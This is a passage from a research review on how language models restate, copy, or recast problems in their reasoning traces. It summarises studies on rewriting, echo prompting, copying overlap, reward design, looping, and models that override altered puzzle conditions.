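| Causality: judge a cause | Concept Reduction (+23.2) | |
| Planning: schedule under constraints | Typed Reformulation (+33.6) | |
| Optimization, design, verification | Typed Reformulation | |
| Computation: calculate a result | Concept Reduction (+6.8), Typed Reformulation (+6.0) | |

These figures still count the best version within each kind, so Concept Reduction gets three tries at every problem and its gains are too high. The losses are more convincing, since extra tries could only have made them smaller. The planning result comes from only 46 problems.

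In one case where rewriting did harm, the original question asked how a typical person would judge the cause of an event at work, and GPT-4o-mini answered correctly. Typed Reformulation recast the question as something like a policy evaluation and added detail about the scenario, and the model got it wrong. The added detail also seems to come close to breaking the rule that a rewrite must leave the task unchanged.

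Computation problems, the type closest to the school arithmetic used in most research on echoes, gained relatively little. A short word problem has little incidental detail to remove, and its goal is usually clear.

### Choosing a rewrite in advance

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these preferences could guide the choice of rewrite on 1,064 new problems. GPT-4o chose a rewrite or the original for each problem, using a table of which rewrites had worked on which types of problem. It kept the original if it was uncertain or if the problem was already short and explicit. A filter also rejected poor rewrites.

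This rule rewrote 199 problems and raised accuracy on them by an average of 11.0 points across eight models. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.2 points, and the other seven models gained an average of 8.1. GPT-5-mini gained 2.0 points, or about four problems. Over the whole set, including the problems the rule did not rewrite, average accuracy rose by 2 points. The gain was 3.0 points in logic, 0.5 in mathematics and close to zero in code.

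Without the table, GPT-4o chose to rewrite 208 problems, and accuracy on them fell by 5.6 points. Choosing rewrites at random, with the same filter as the learned rule, raised accuracy by 0.8 points. GPT-4o's unaided choices apparently didn't go through this filter, so some of the drop may come from bad rewrites rather than from a bad match between rewrite and problem.

The figures for unaided choice are also inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.0 point on the 208 rewritten problems, or about two correct answers, but its score on the full set fell by 6.7 points, or about 71 answers. The other problems kept their original wording, so their results shouldn't have changed. The learned rule's figures are mostly consistent, which makes its gain over the original wording more reliable than its lead over unaided choice.

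### Earlier prompts that asked for a rephrasing

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, told GPT-4 to rephrase and expand a question before answering it. They wanted to remove ambiguities that people don't notice. For example, when asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days.

Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%. Clearer questions may not explain the whole gain. One of the largest improvements, from 21.4% to 86.8%, was on joining the last letters of four names. That question is hardly ambiguous, but writing out the letters one at a time would help, and the prompt may have led GPT-4 to write more of its working. On a test of common sense with well-written questions, the gain was only 1.4 points.

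Later results were less favourable. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025) compared 14 prompting techniques on ten software tasks with four models. Rephrase and Respond ranked best in one of the 40 task-model combinations and worst in five. However, when a model left out the required markers around its answer, the researchers scored the whole response, which could penalise a technique that adds text.

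*Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) helps explain why rephrasing can look both powerful and useless. GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased GSM8K problems and tried to solve the original and the paraphrase 40 times each. The paraphrase raised the success rate by more than 25 points on 11.7% of problems and lowered it by more than 25 points on 13%. Chance would produce changes that large, in either direction, on no more than about 3% of problems. Wording therefore mattered a great deal for some problems, but a paraphrase was about as likely to hurt as to help. Choosing the better version of each problem afterwards keeps only the gains.

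### A copy and a recasting compared

Mekala, Razeghi and Singh (2023), in *EchoPrompt*, directly compared copying with recasting. They gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 worked examples in which the solver restated the problem before reasoning, and the model did the same on new problems. The restatement either copied the problem exactly or recast it in compound sentences, in short simple sentences, or with the final question moved to the front.

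The table shows accuracy in percent. The average covers three sets of arithmetic problems and three sets of questions about passages. In the last column, the model had to solve the problem from the recasting alone.

| Restatement | Average of six tasks | GSM8K | GSM8K, original removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 61.1 | |
| Exact copy | 75.5 | 63.5 | |
| Compound sentences | 76.4 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
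| Question first | 75.9 | 64.4 | 55.1 |
| Short sentences | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.3 |

Copying the problem produced about three-quarters of the gain from the best recasting, and did better than recasting it in short sentences. No form was best on every task. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a second version of the question, whatever its form. This result fits re-encoding better than interpretation. However, these recastings change only the sentence structure, and writing equations or subgoals might give a larger advantage over copying.

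The wording of the instruction can matter more than the form of the restatement. Without worked examples, adding "Let's repeat the question" to the instruction to think step by step lowered the model's GSM8K score from 49.3% to 44.6%. Replacing "repeat" with "reiterate" raised the score to 51.1%.

### When the model recasts the problem for itself

A restatement in a reasoning trace adds to the original question, whereas most of Zhang and colleagues' rewrites replaced it. Mekala and colleagues' results suggest that recasting is much safer when the original remains available. Moving the question to the front lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points when the prompt contained only the recast problem, but raised it by 3.3 points when the prompt also contained the original. A model that loses a detail in its own restatement can still find it in the prompt, so the large losses from Typed Reformulation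 might be smaller in a reasoning trace.

Accuracy also seems to depend little on whether the model writes the restatement or receives it. When Mekala and colleagues supplied the model's compound-sentence version in the prompt, GSM8K accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 65.9% when the model wrote it while answering. For exact copies, the two scores were 63.4% and 63.5%.

It is more of a limitation that the same model has to rewrite and solve the problem, because a model that misunderstands a problem will probably carry the misunderstanding into its restatement. Deng and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, a small open model, questions rephrased either by itself or by GPT-4, along with the originals. GPT-4's versions raised its accuracy by 3.6 to 5.0 points more than its own did on five tasks. With 105 to 369 questions per task, each difference is small, but all five favour GPT-4's versions.

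The quality of the restatement matters even more when the recasting is formal. *GeoReform* (2026) describes a method for improving formal descriptions of geometry problems. These descriptions can distract the solver if they are too long, or omit a necessary constraint if they are too brief. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 33.5% on multiple-choice questions without a description, 42.0% with an initial version, and 56.0% after another model analyzed the failures and revised how the descriptions were written.

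Training can also target the rewriting itself. In *Rewrite What Matters* (2026), a model rewrites questions in various languages and earns a reward only if a separate, fixed solver answers correctly. Because this reward depends on how the rewrite affects the solver, it is a much clearer signal about when to recast a problem than a reward for a whole trace.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, separate copying from recasting in reasoning traces. They label a passage "Extraction" if it identifies facts given in the problem and "Direct mapping" if it turns words into formal expressions, such as "x is greater than 3" into x > 3. They trained a simple classifier to recognise these and six other operations from a model's internal states. For Qwen3-8B, it ranked a passage with a given operation above one without it 94% of the time on average, compared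 with 85% for a classifier that used only the words. The model therefore seems to represent differences between the operations that go beyond wording. But the study used only correct traces, so it can't show whether recasting makes a right answer more likely.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared correct and incorrect traces. They had GPT-4.1 score 28 features of reasoning from 0 (absent) to 2 (present) and adjusted the scores for length. The results are for 450 traces by 15 models on 30 problems.

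| Feature | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reformulating the problem | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Dividing it into parts | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Focusing on relevant details | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| Generalising from specific cases | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.80 | 1.25 |

Reformulation was more common in correct traces, but so were most other features, including ordinary forward reasoning. The traces may have contained more of everything on the easier problems. Selecting details and dividing the problem into parts differed more between correct and incorrect traces than reformulation did.

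In Li, Kargupta and colleagues' larger collection of traces, the sequence most associated with success began by picking out relevant details, while models most often began by reasoning forward. The researchers turned the successful sequences into instructions and placed them before problems that each model had already attempted, half of which it had answered correctly. The five strongest models gained 9.7 points on loosely defined problems such as dilemmas, but only 1.2 on algorithmic ones. The five weakest lost 3.6 points on average across all problem types. The instructions covered the whole reasoning process, so the gains don't show that representing the problem first caused the improvement.

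Recasting the problem partway through a trace may be a sign that the model is struggling. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched over a million traces from small models during reinforcement learning for changes of strategy, which include new ways of representing a problem, such as parsing a crossword clue differently. Only about 6.3% of traces contained one, training didn't make them more common, and they usually accompanied lower accuracy. That could be because models change strategy mainly when they are already failing. When the researchers prompted uncertain models to reconsider the problem, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points, but the prompt didn't ask for a new representation.

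A more direct test would be to sample many traces for each question and compare the accuracy of those that begin by copying the problem, those that begin by recasting it, and those that do neither. Researchers could then replace a model's recasting with an exact copy and let the model continue from there, which would show whether recasting helps more than rereading the problem.

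## When does restating waste effort or lead to wrong answers?

Copying a short word problem uses a few dozen tokens and seldom does harm while the original stays in the prompt. Restating wastes many tokens when the prompt is long and the model copies from it indiscriminately, or when the model is stuck and repeats a known fact instead of taking the next step. Restating leads most directly to wrong answers when it changes the problem.

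### Copying from a long prompt

*Copy Less, Ground More* measures copying with an overlap rate. Take a trace y of m tokens and slide a window of n tokens along it. The overlap rate is the share of windows whose contents also appear somewhere in the prompt x:

Overlapₙ(y‖x) = (number of windows of y that occur in x) / (m − n + 1)

The measure includes a lot of ordinary shared wording at n = 3, but at n = 10 a match almost always means that the model copied a passage.

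The researchers tested seven models on GSM-Infinite, a benchmark that scatters the facts of an arithmetic problem among many irrelevant numerical statements. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations to solve. A program writes the problems, so the researchers know exactly which sentences matter. All seven models copied more as the prompts grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 copied least. Its overlap rate, measured with three-token windows, rose only from 20.0% to 29.7%, while Qwen-3.5-Plus's reached 70.8%.

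Heavy copying went with failure. The table combines the published results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the longest prompts, using ten-token windows.

| Overlap rate | Traces | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20–40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40–60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Traces with less than 40% copying averaged about 21,000 tokens, while those with the heaviest copying ran to more than 58,000. But only 121 of the 1,050 traces were above 40%, and they account for about a quarter of the wrong answers. The model also did best with a moderate amount of copying rather than the least.

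Harder problems could cause both more copying and more errors, but even among problems that need the same number of operations, accuracy fell sharply when copying exceeded 40%. This comparison controls for only one kind of difficulty. Two problems with equally long solutions can differ in how hard it is to find the relevant sentences, and a model may copy more because it hasn't found them yet. Copying can also cause failure by using up the token limit. Two smaller Qwen models ran out of tokens in most of the traces with the most copying.

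Which parts of the prompt a model copies seems to matter more than how much it copies. The researchers divided each prompt into the sentences needed for the solution and the rest, and measured how much each trace overlapped with each part. DeepSeek-V3.2 copied more of the needed sentences and less of the rest in its correct traces than in its wrong ones. Five of the six other models also copied more selectively when they were right. The exception, Claude Opus 4.5, copied too little for the comparison to be informative.

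This is therefore not evidence against echoing a short problem. Every sentence of the robe problem is relevant, so copying it in full doesn't repeat irrelevant details.

### Rewarding a model for copying the right parts

The same researchers trained models with a reward they call GEAR, for Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward:

R = R_acc + 0.1 × Overlap₃(y‖evidence) − 0.3 × Overlap₃(y‖distractors)

R_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer whose trace overlaps 20% with the evidence and 30% with the distractors scores 1 + 0.02 − 0.09 = 0.93. A wrong answer scores at most 0.1 and a right one at least 0.7, so copying well can't make up for a wrong answer.

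Researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models on 3,200 problems with prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, then tested them on other long-context benchmarks. These are the average scores for the smallest model, which has 9 billion parameters.

| Reward during training | Prompts up to 32,000 tokens | Prompts up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Right answers only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
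| Right answers and evidence bonus | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Right answers and distractor penalty | 72.0 | not reported |
| GEAR (all three terms) | 81.3 | 74.8 |

GEAR outperformed the reward based only on correct answers by 4.6 points on the longer prompts, the largest gain in the study. The other gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 points.

Adding only the evidence bonus or only the copying penalty made the model worse than rewarding right answers alone. A model can earn the bonus by copying everything, and something like this seems to have happened. On the Ruler retrieval test, the bonus alone doubled the length of a larger model's reasoning from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens and slightly increased its copying. With both terms, the reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens and the overlap rate fell from 35.7% to 27.0%. The researchers think the penalty alone discouraged useful copying as well as useless copying, but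 they give no overlap rates for that version.

Harder problems could explain the correlations, but they can't explain why one of these models did better, because the models started out identical and took the same tests. The penalty alone didn't help, which suggests that not all copying is harmful.

It is less clear that the reduced copying caused the gain. GEAR rewards a model for quoting the relevant sentences even when its answer is wrong, so the model may improve because it learns to find evidence, and copy less as a by-product. The table also gives only one score per setting, and scores can vary between training runs.

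In one of the paper's examples, copying less was not enough to solve the task, which was to find the three most frequent words in a long list of invented ones. Before the extra training, the model copied the list until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. After training on right answers alone, its overlap rate was 0%, but it repeated the word "hldjac" until it reached the same limit. The GEAR model answered correctly in 2,920 tokens with an overlap rate of 0.6%.

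### Returning to the question during a calculation

On short problems, when a model restates the problem may matter more than how much it restates. Li and colleagues used their sentence labels in a logistic regression to predict which of 500 traces by five reasoning models ended in a right answer. The predictors included the length of each trace, the share of each label, and how often each label followed each of the others. The table lists the strongest coefficients that involve Read, the label for restating. Implement is the label for carrying out a calculation, and Monitor is the label for pauses and hesitation.

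| Change of label | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Implement → Read | −0.32 |
| Verify → Read | −0.25 |
| Monitor → Read | −0.22 |
| Read → Read | +0.17 |
| Read → Monitor | +0.18 |
| Read → Verify | +0.27 |

Returning to the question from a calculation (Implement → Read), a check or a pause predicts failure, while going from the question to a check (Read → Verify) predicts success. If the researchers standardised these features, as is usual for this method, a trace one standard deviation above average has its odds of success multiplied by about 0.73 for Implement → Read and about 1.31 for Read → Verify. The overall share of Read is not among the ten strongest predictors of either success or failure.

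Li and colleagues interpret Implement → Read as a sign that the calculation has broken down. A model that returns to the question halfway through a calculation often does so because something doesn't fit, so these traces would do worse than average even if re-reading helped every one of them. The regression controls for trace length but not problem difficulty.

The experiments by Hao and colleagues also favour this explanation. Their cue to look back at the question corrected some failed traces, although some of the improvement may have come from the cue itself rather than the re-reading. If late re-reading usually caused failure, we would not expect it to help such traces.

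Re-reading can still do harm when the model already has the right answer. In another example from *Copy Less, Ground More*, a model had to choose the one true statement about two research papers. It identified the right option early, went back over the same evidence 15 times, usually after the word "Wait", and then chose a wrong one. This is only a single trace. An experimenter could estimate how common the problem is by resampling traces from just before the model re-reads the question.

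### Repeating a fact when the next step is hard

Some models return to the question again and again, stuck repeating the same fact. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appears in it at least 20 times. They tested open reasoning models on AIME problems at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one.

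At that setting, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

In one problem, the letters A to L are paired into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept rederiving that each word is a sorted pair, which was given in the problem, and finally repeated one such sentence endlessly. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B the text from before this loop, that model continued without looping and made substantial progress.

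Pipis and colleagues explain this by what a student model can learn from its teacher. Suppose that at a certain point the teacher takes the right next step with probability 1 − p and restates a known fact with probability p. The right step varies from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of n candidates is the right one. Training then leads it to spread the probability evenly over the candidates:

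P(right next step) = (1 − p) / n, P(restating) = p

When p = 0.3, the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates with probability 0.3. A student that splits the 0.7 evenly between two candidate steps gives each 0.35, so the right step is still more likely than restating. With three candidates, each gets only 0.23, and restating becomes the most probable action. At temperature 0, the student then restates the fact, ends up in almost the same position and restates it again. The researchers also found that models grow more confident in continuing a repetition the longer it lasts.

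One experiment trained a small model to find a path through a graph where five routes leave one junction. In the training data, the right step appeared 70% of the time and a return to the start 30% of the time. At temperature 0, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a route at random. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping. But even after the researchers added some exploration of wrong routes to the training data, the model's paths at temperature 1 were 2.7 times as long as those of a perfect learner.

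Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest wrote the most restatement in Li and colleagues' counts, which fits the theory. The theory might also apply to the opening echo, since copying a question is easy and choosing a first step can be hard. But models also echo very easy problems, and imitation of the teacher's openings explains that more simply.

A loop can also consist of a repeated mistake rather than restating. In another trace, the small OpenThinker model made the same mistake about divisibility by 11 several times, reaching the same contradiction and starting over each time.

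Developers usually recommend a temperature high enough to prevent most loops, so endless restating should be uncommon in ordinary use, but it could affect experiments. Hao and colleagues tested Echoic Prompting with deterministic decoding on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that Pipis and colleagues found to loop at low temperatures. Inserting a reminder and the question may have helped partly by breaking loops, and any sufficiently different text might have done the same.

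### How much repetition could a trace lose?

Loops are an extreme case of wasted text, but even successful traces contain a great deal that the model could do without. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct traces after each step and made the model answer immediately. If k* is the smallest number of opening steps that gives the right answer in a trace of N steps, the trace's redundancy is

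ρ = 1 − k*/N

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four reasoning models and two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. In six of the eight model-benchmark pairs, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the correct traces.

One MATH problem is to find a + b, given that the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. The first step of DeepSeek-R1's trace restates the problem and solves it. Since x can be anything except 0, a and b are both 0, and so is their sum. In another 85 steps, the model rederives the result in several ways, discusses whether "log" means the natural logarithm, and tries reading the expression as the logarithm of 2 to base x. The trace's redundancy is 1 − 1/86, or 98.8%.

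Zhai and colleagues define k* as at least 1, so this measure always keeps the first step and can't count an opening echo as waste. It also can't show that the echo helped, because it doesn't separate problems the model could solve after one step from problems it could solve with no reasoning.

They also deleted single steps, possibly including the opening, from complete traces. This changed the answer in 0.9% of cases on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, none of the 698 deletions changed the answer. If those traces opened with echoes, as R1's usually do, the answers didn't depend on keeping them. But the rest of the trace still contained the solution and usually the answer, so almost any step would seem unnecessary in this test.

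Repetition is also a poor sign that the model has finished. In one experiment, stopping R1 as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number cut the text by 68%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate result before using it.

Zhai and colleagues attribute redundancy to rewards that ignore length. They prove that no policy with a finite average stopping time is optimal under such a reward, because a policy that keeps trying can always succeed more often. But the policy in their proof gains by attempting new steps rather than repeating old ones, so the theorem doesn't explain why models restate.

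People who read reasoning about code find some repetition wasteful too. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had 21 graduate students judge the reasoning of six models on 100 programming tasks. Redundancy, which includes repeating the plan or information from the task, appeared in about 23% of the 600 cases. Incomplete reasoning was almost twice as common, at 44.5%, and in these cases the models often missed a requirement or an unusual input. The researchers had told the models to present their reasoning in numbered steps, which averaged about six per task, so raw traces may contain more repetition.

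Whether a restatement counted as redundant seems to have depended partly on where it appeared. One task was to generate random strings until one matched a given pattern. The model's reasoning began by restating this requirement, but Xue and colleagues criticise only two later steps, a summary of the plan and a walk through the supplied example. On another task, the model used the wrong function name and left out some of the required opening lines. Repeating those lines exactly might have prevented the error. On the harder tasks, less complete reasoning was associated with more failures, though the correlation was weak (−0.22).

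### Restatements that change the problem

Repeating a requirement helps only if the model repeats it correctly and then follows it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* by altering well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked.

One altered puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which each pair of rabbits matures and then produces a new pair every month. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A non-reasoning model gave this answer, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. In another case, the puzzle's text included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated this as a typo.

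The researchers gave each model 80 altered puzzles, with 16 attempts at each. They used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning reflected the stated conditions. The table compares each model with thinking off and on, except in the DeepSeek row, which compares the non-reasoning V3 with R1.

| Model | Conditions recognised | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% → 96.3% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
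| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% → 97.4% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0% → 97.3% | 54.0% → 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% → 94.1% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% → 79.7% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B recognised the conditions in 96% of its attempts but solved only 37% of the puzzles. So the model may state the problem correctly early in a trace and later replace it with the familiar version. But the judge could give credit if only part of the early reasoning reflected the conditions, so some of these traces may also have contained a false restatement.

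On 34 altered AIME problems, turning thinking on lowered the share of attempts in which Qwen3-32B recognised the changed conditions from 90.8% to 76.8%, and lowered its accuracy from 43.4% to 29.6%. Stopping its reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on these problems to 51.5%, which suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from later reasoning. But the same limit reduced accuracy on the original AIME problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. The researchers also tried three added instructions, such as a statement that the problem contained no typing errors, and the best of them raised accuracy on the altered problems to 42.7%.

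These rates probably exaggerate how often models misread ordinary questions, because Jang and colleagues designed their problems to invite the mistake. The selection was even more direct in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for which people wrote trivial versions of famous puzzles and were instructed to check that large models still gave the original solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also tests models on slightly altered versions of familiar puzzles. It is also sometimes reasonable for a model to assume that the user made a mistake, since someone who writes out a famous puzzle with one odd detail may have misremembered it.

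Models newer than those from 2025 can still hold on to an early mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests open reasoning models on interactive visual puzzles that they solve from screenshots. When the models formed a wrong belief in the first steps, they questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%. They often invented evidence to defend it. Some of these errors may come from poor vision, and a misread sentence could be easier to correct than a misread picture.

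In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, by contrast, models usually recovered from errors that the researchers had inserted, but these were on problems the models had already solved. A model that misreads a question on its own is prone to that misreading, so it may repeat it when it goes back to check.
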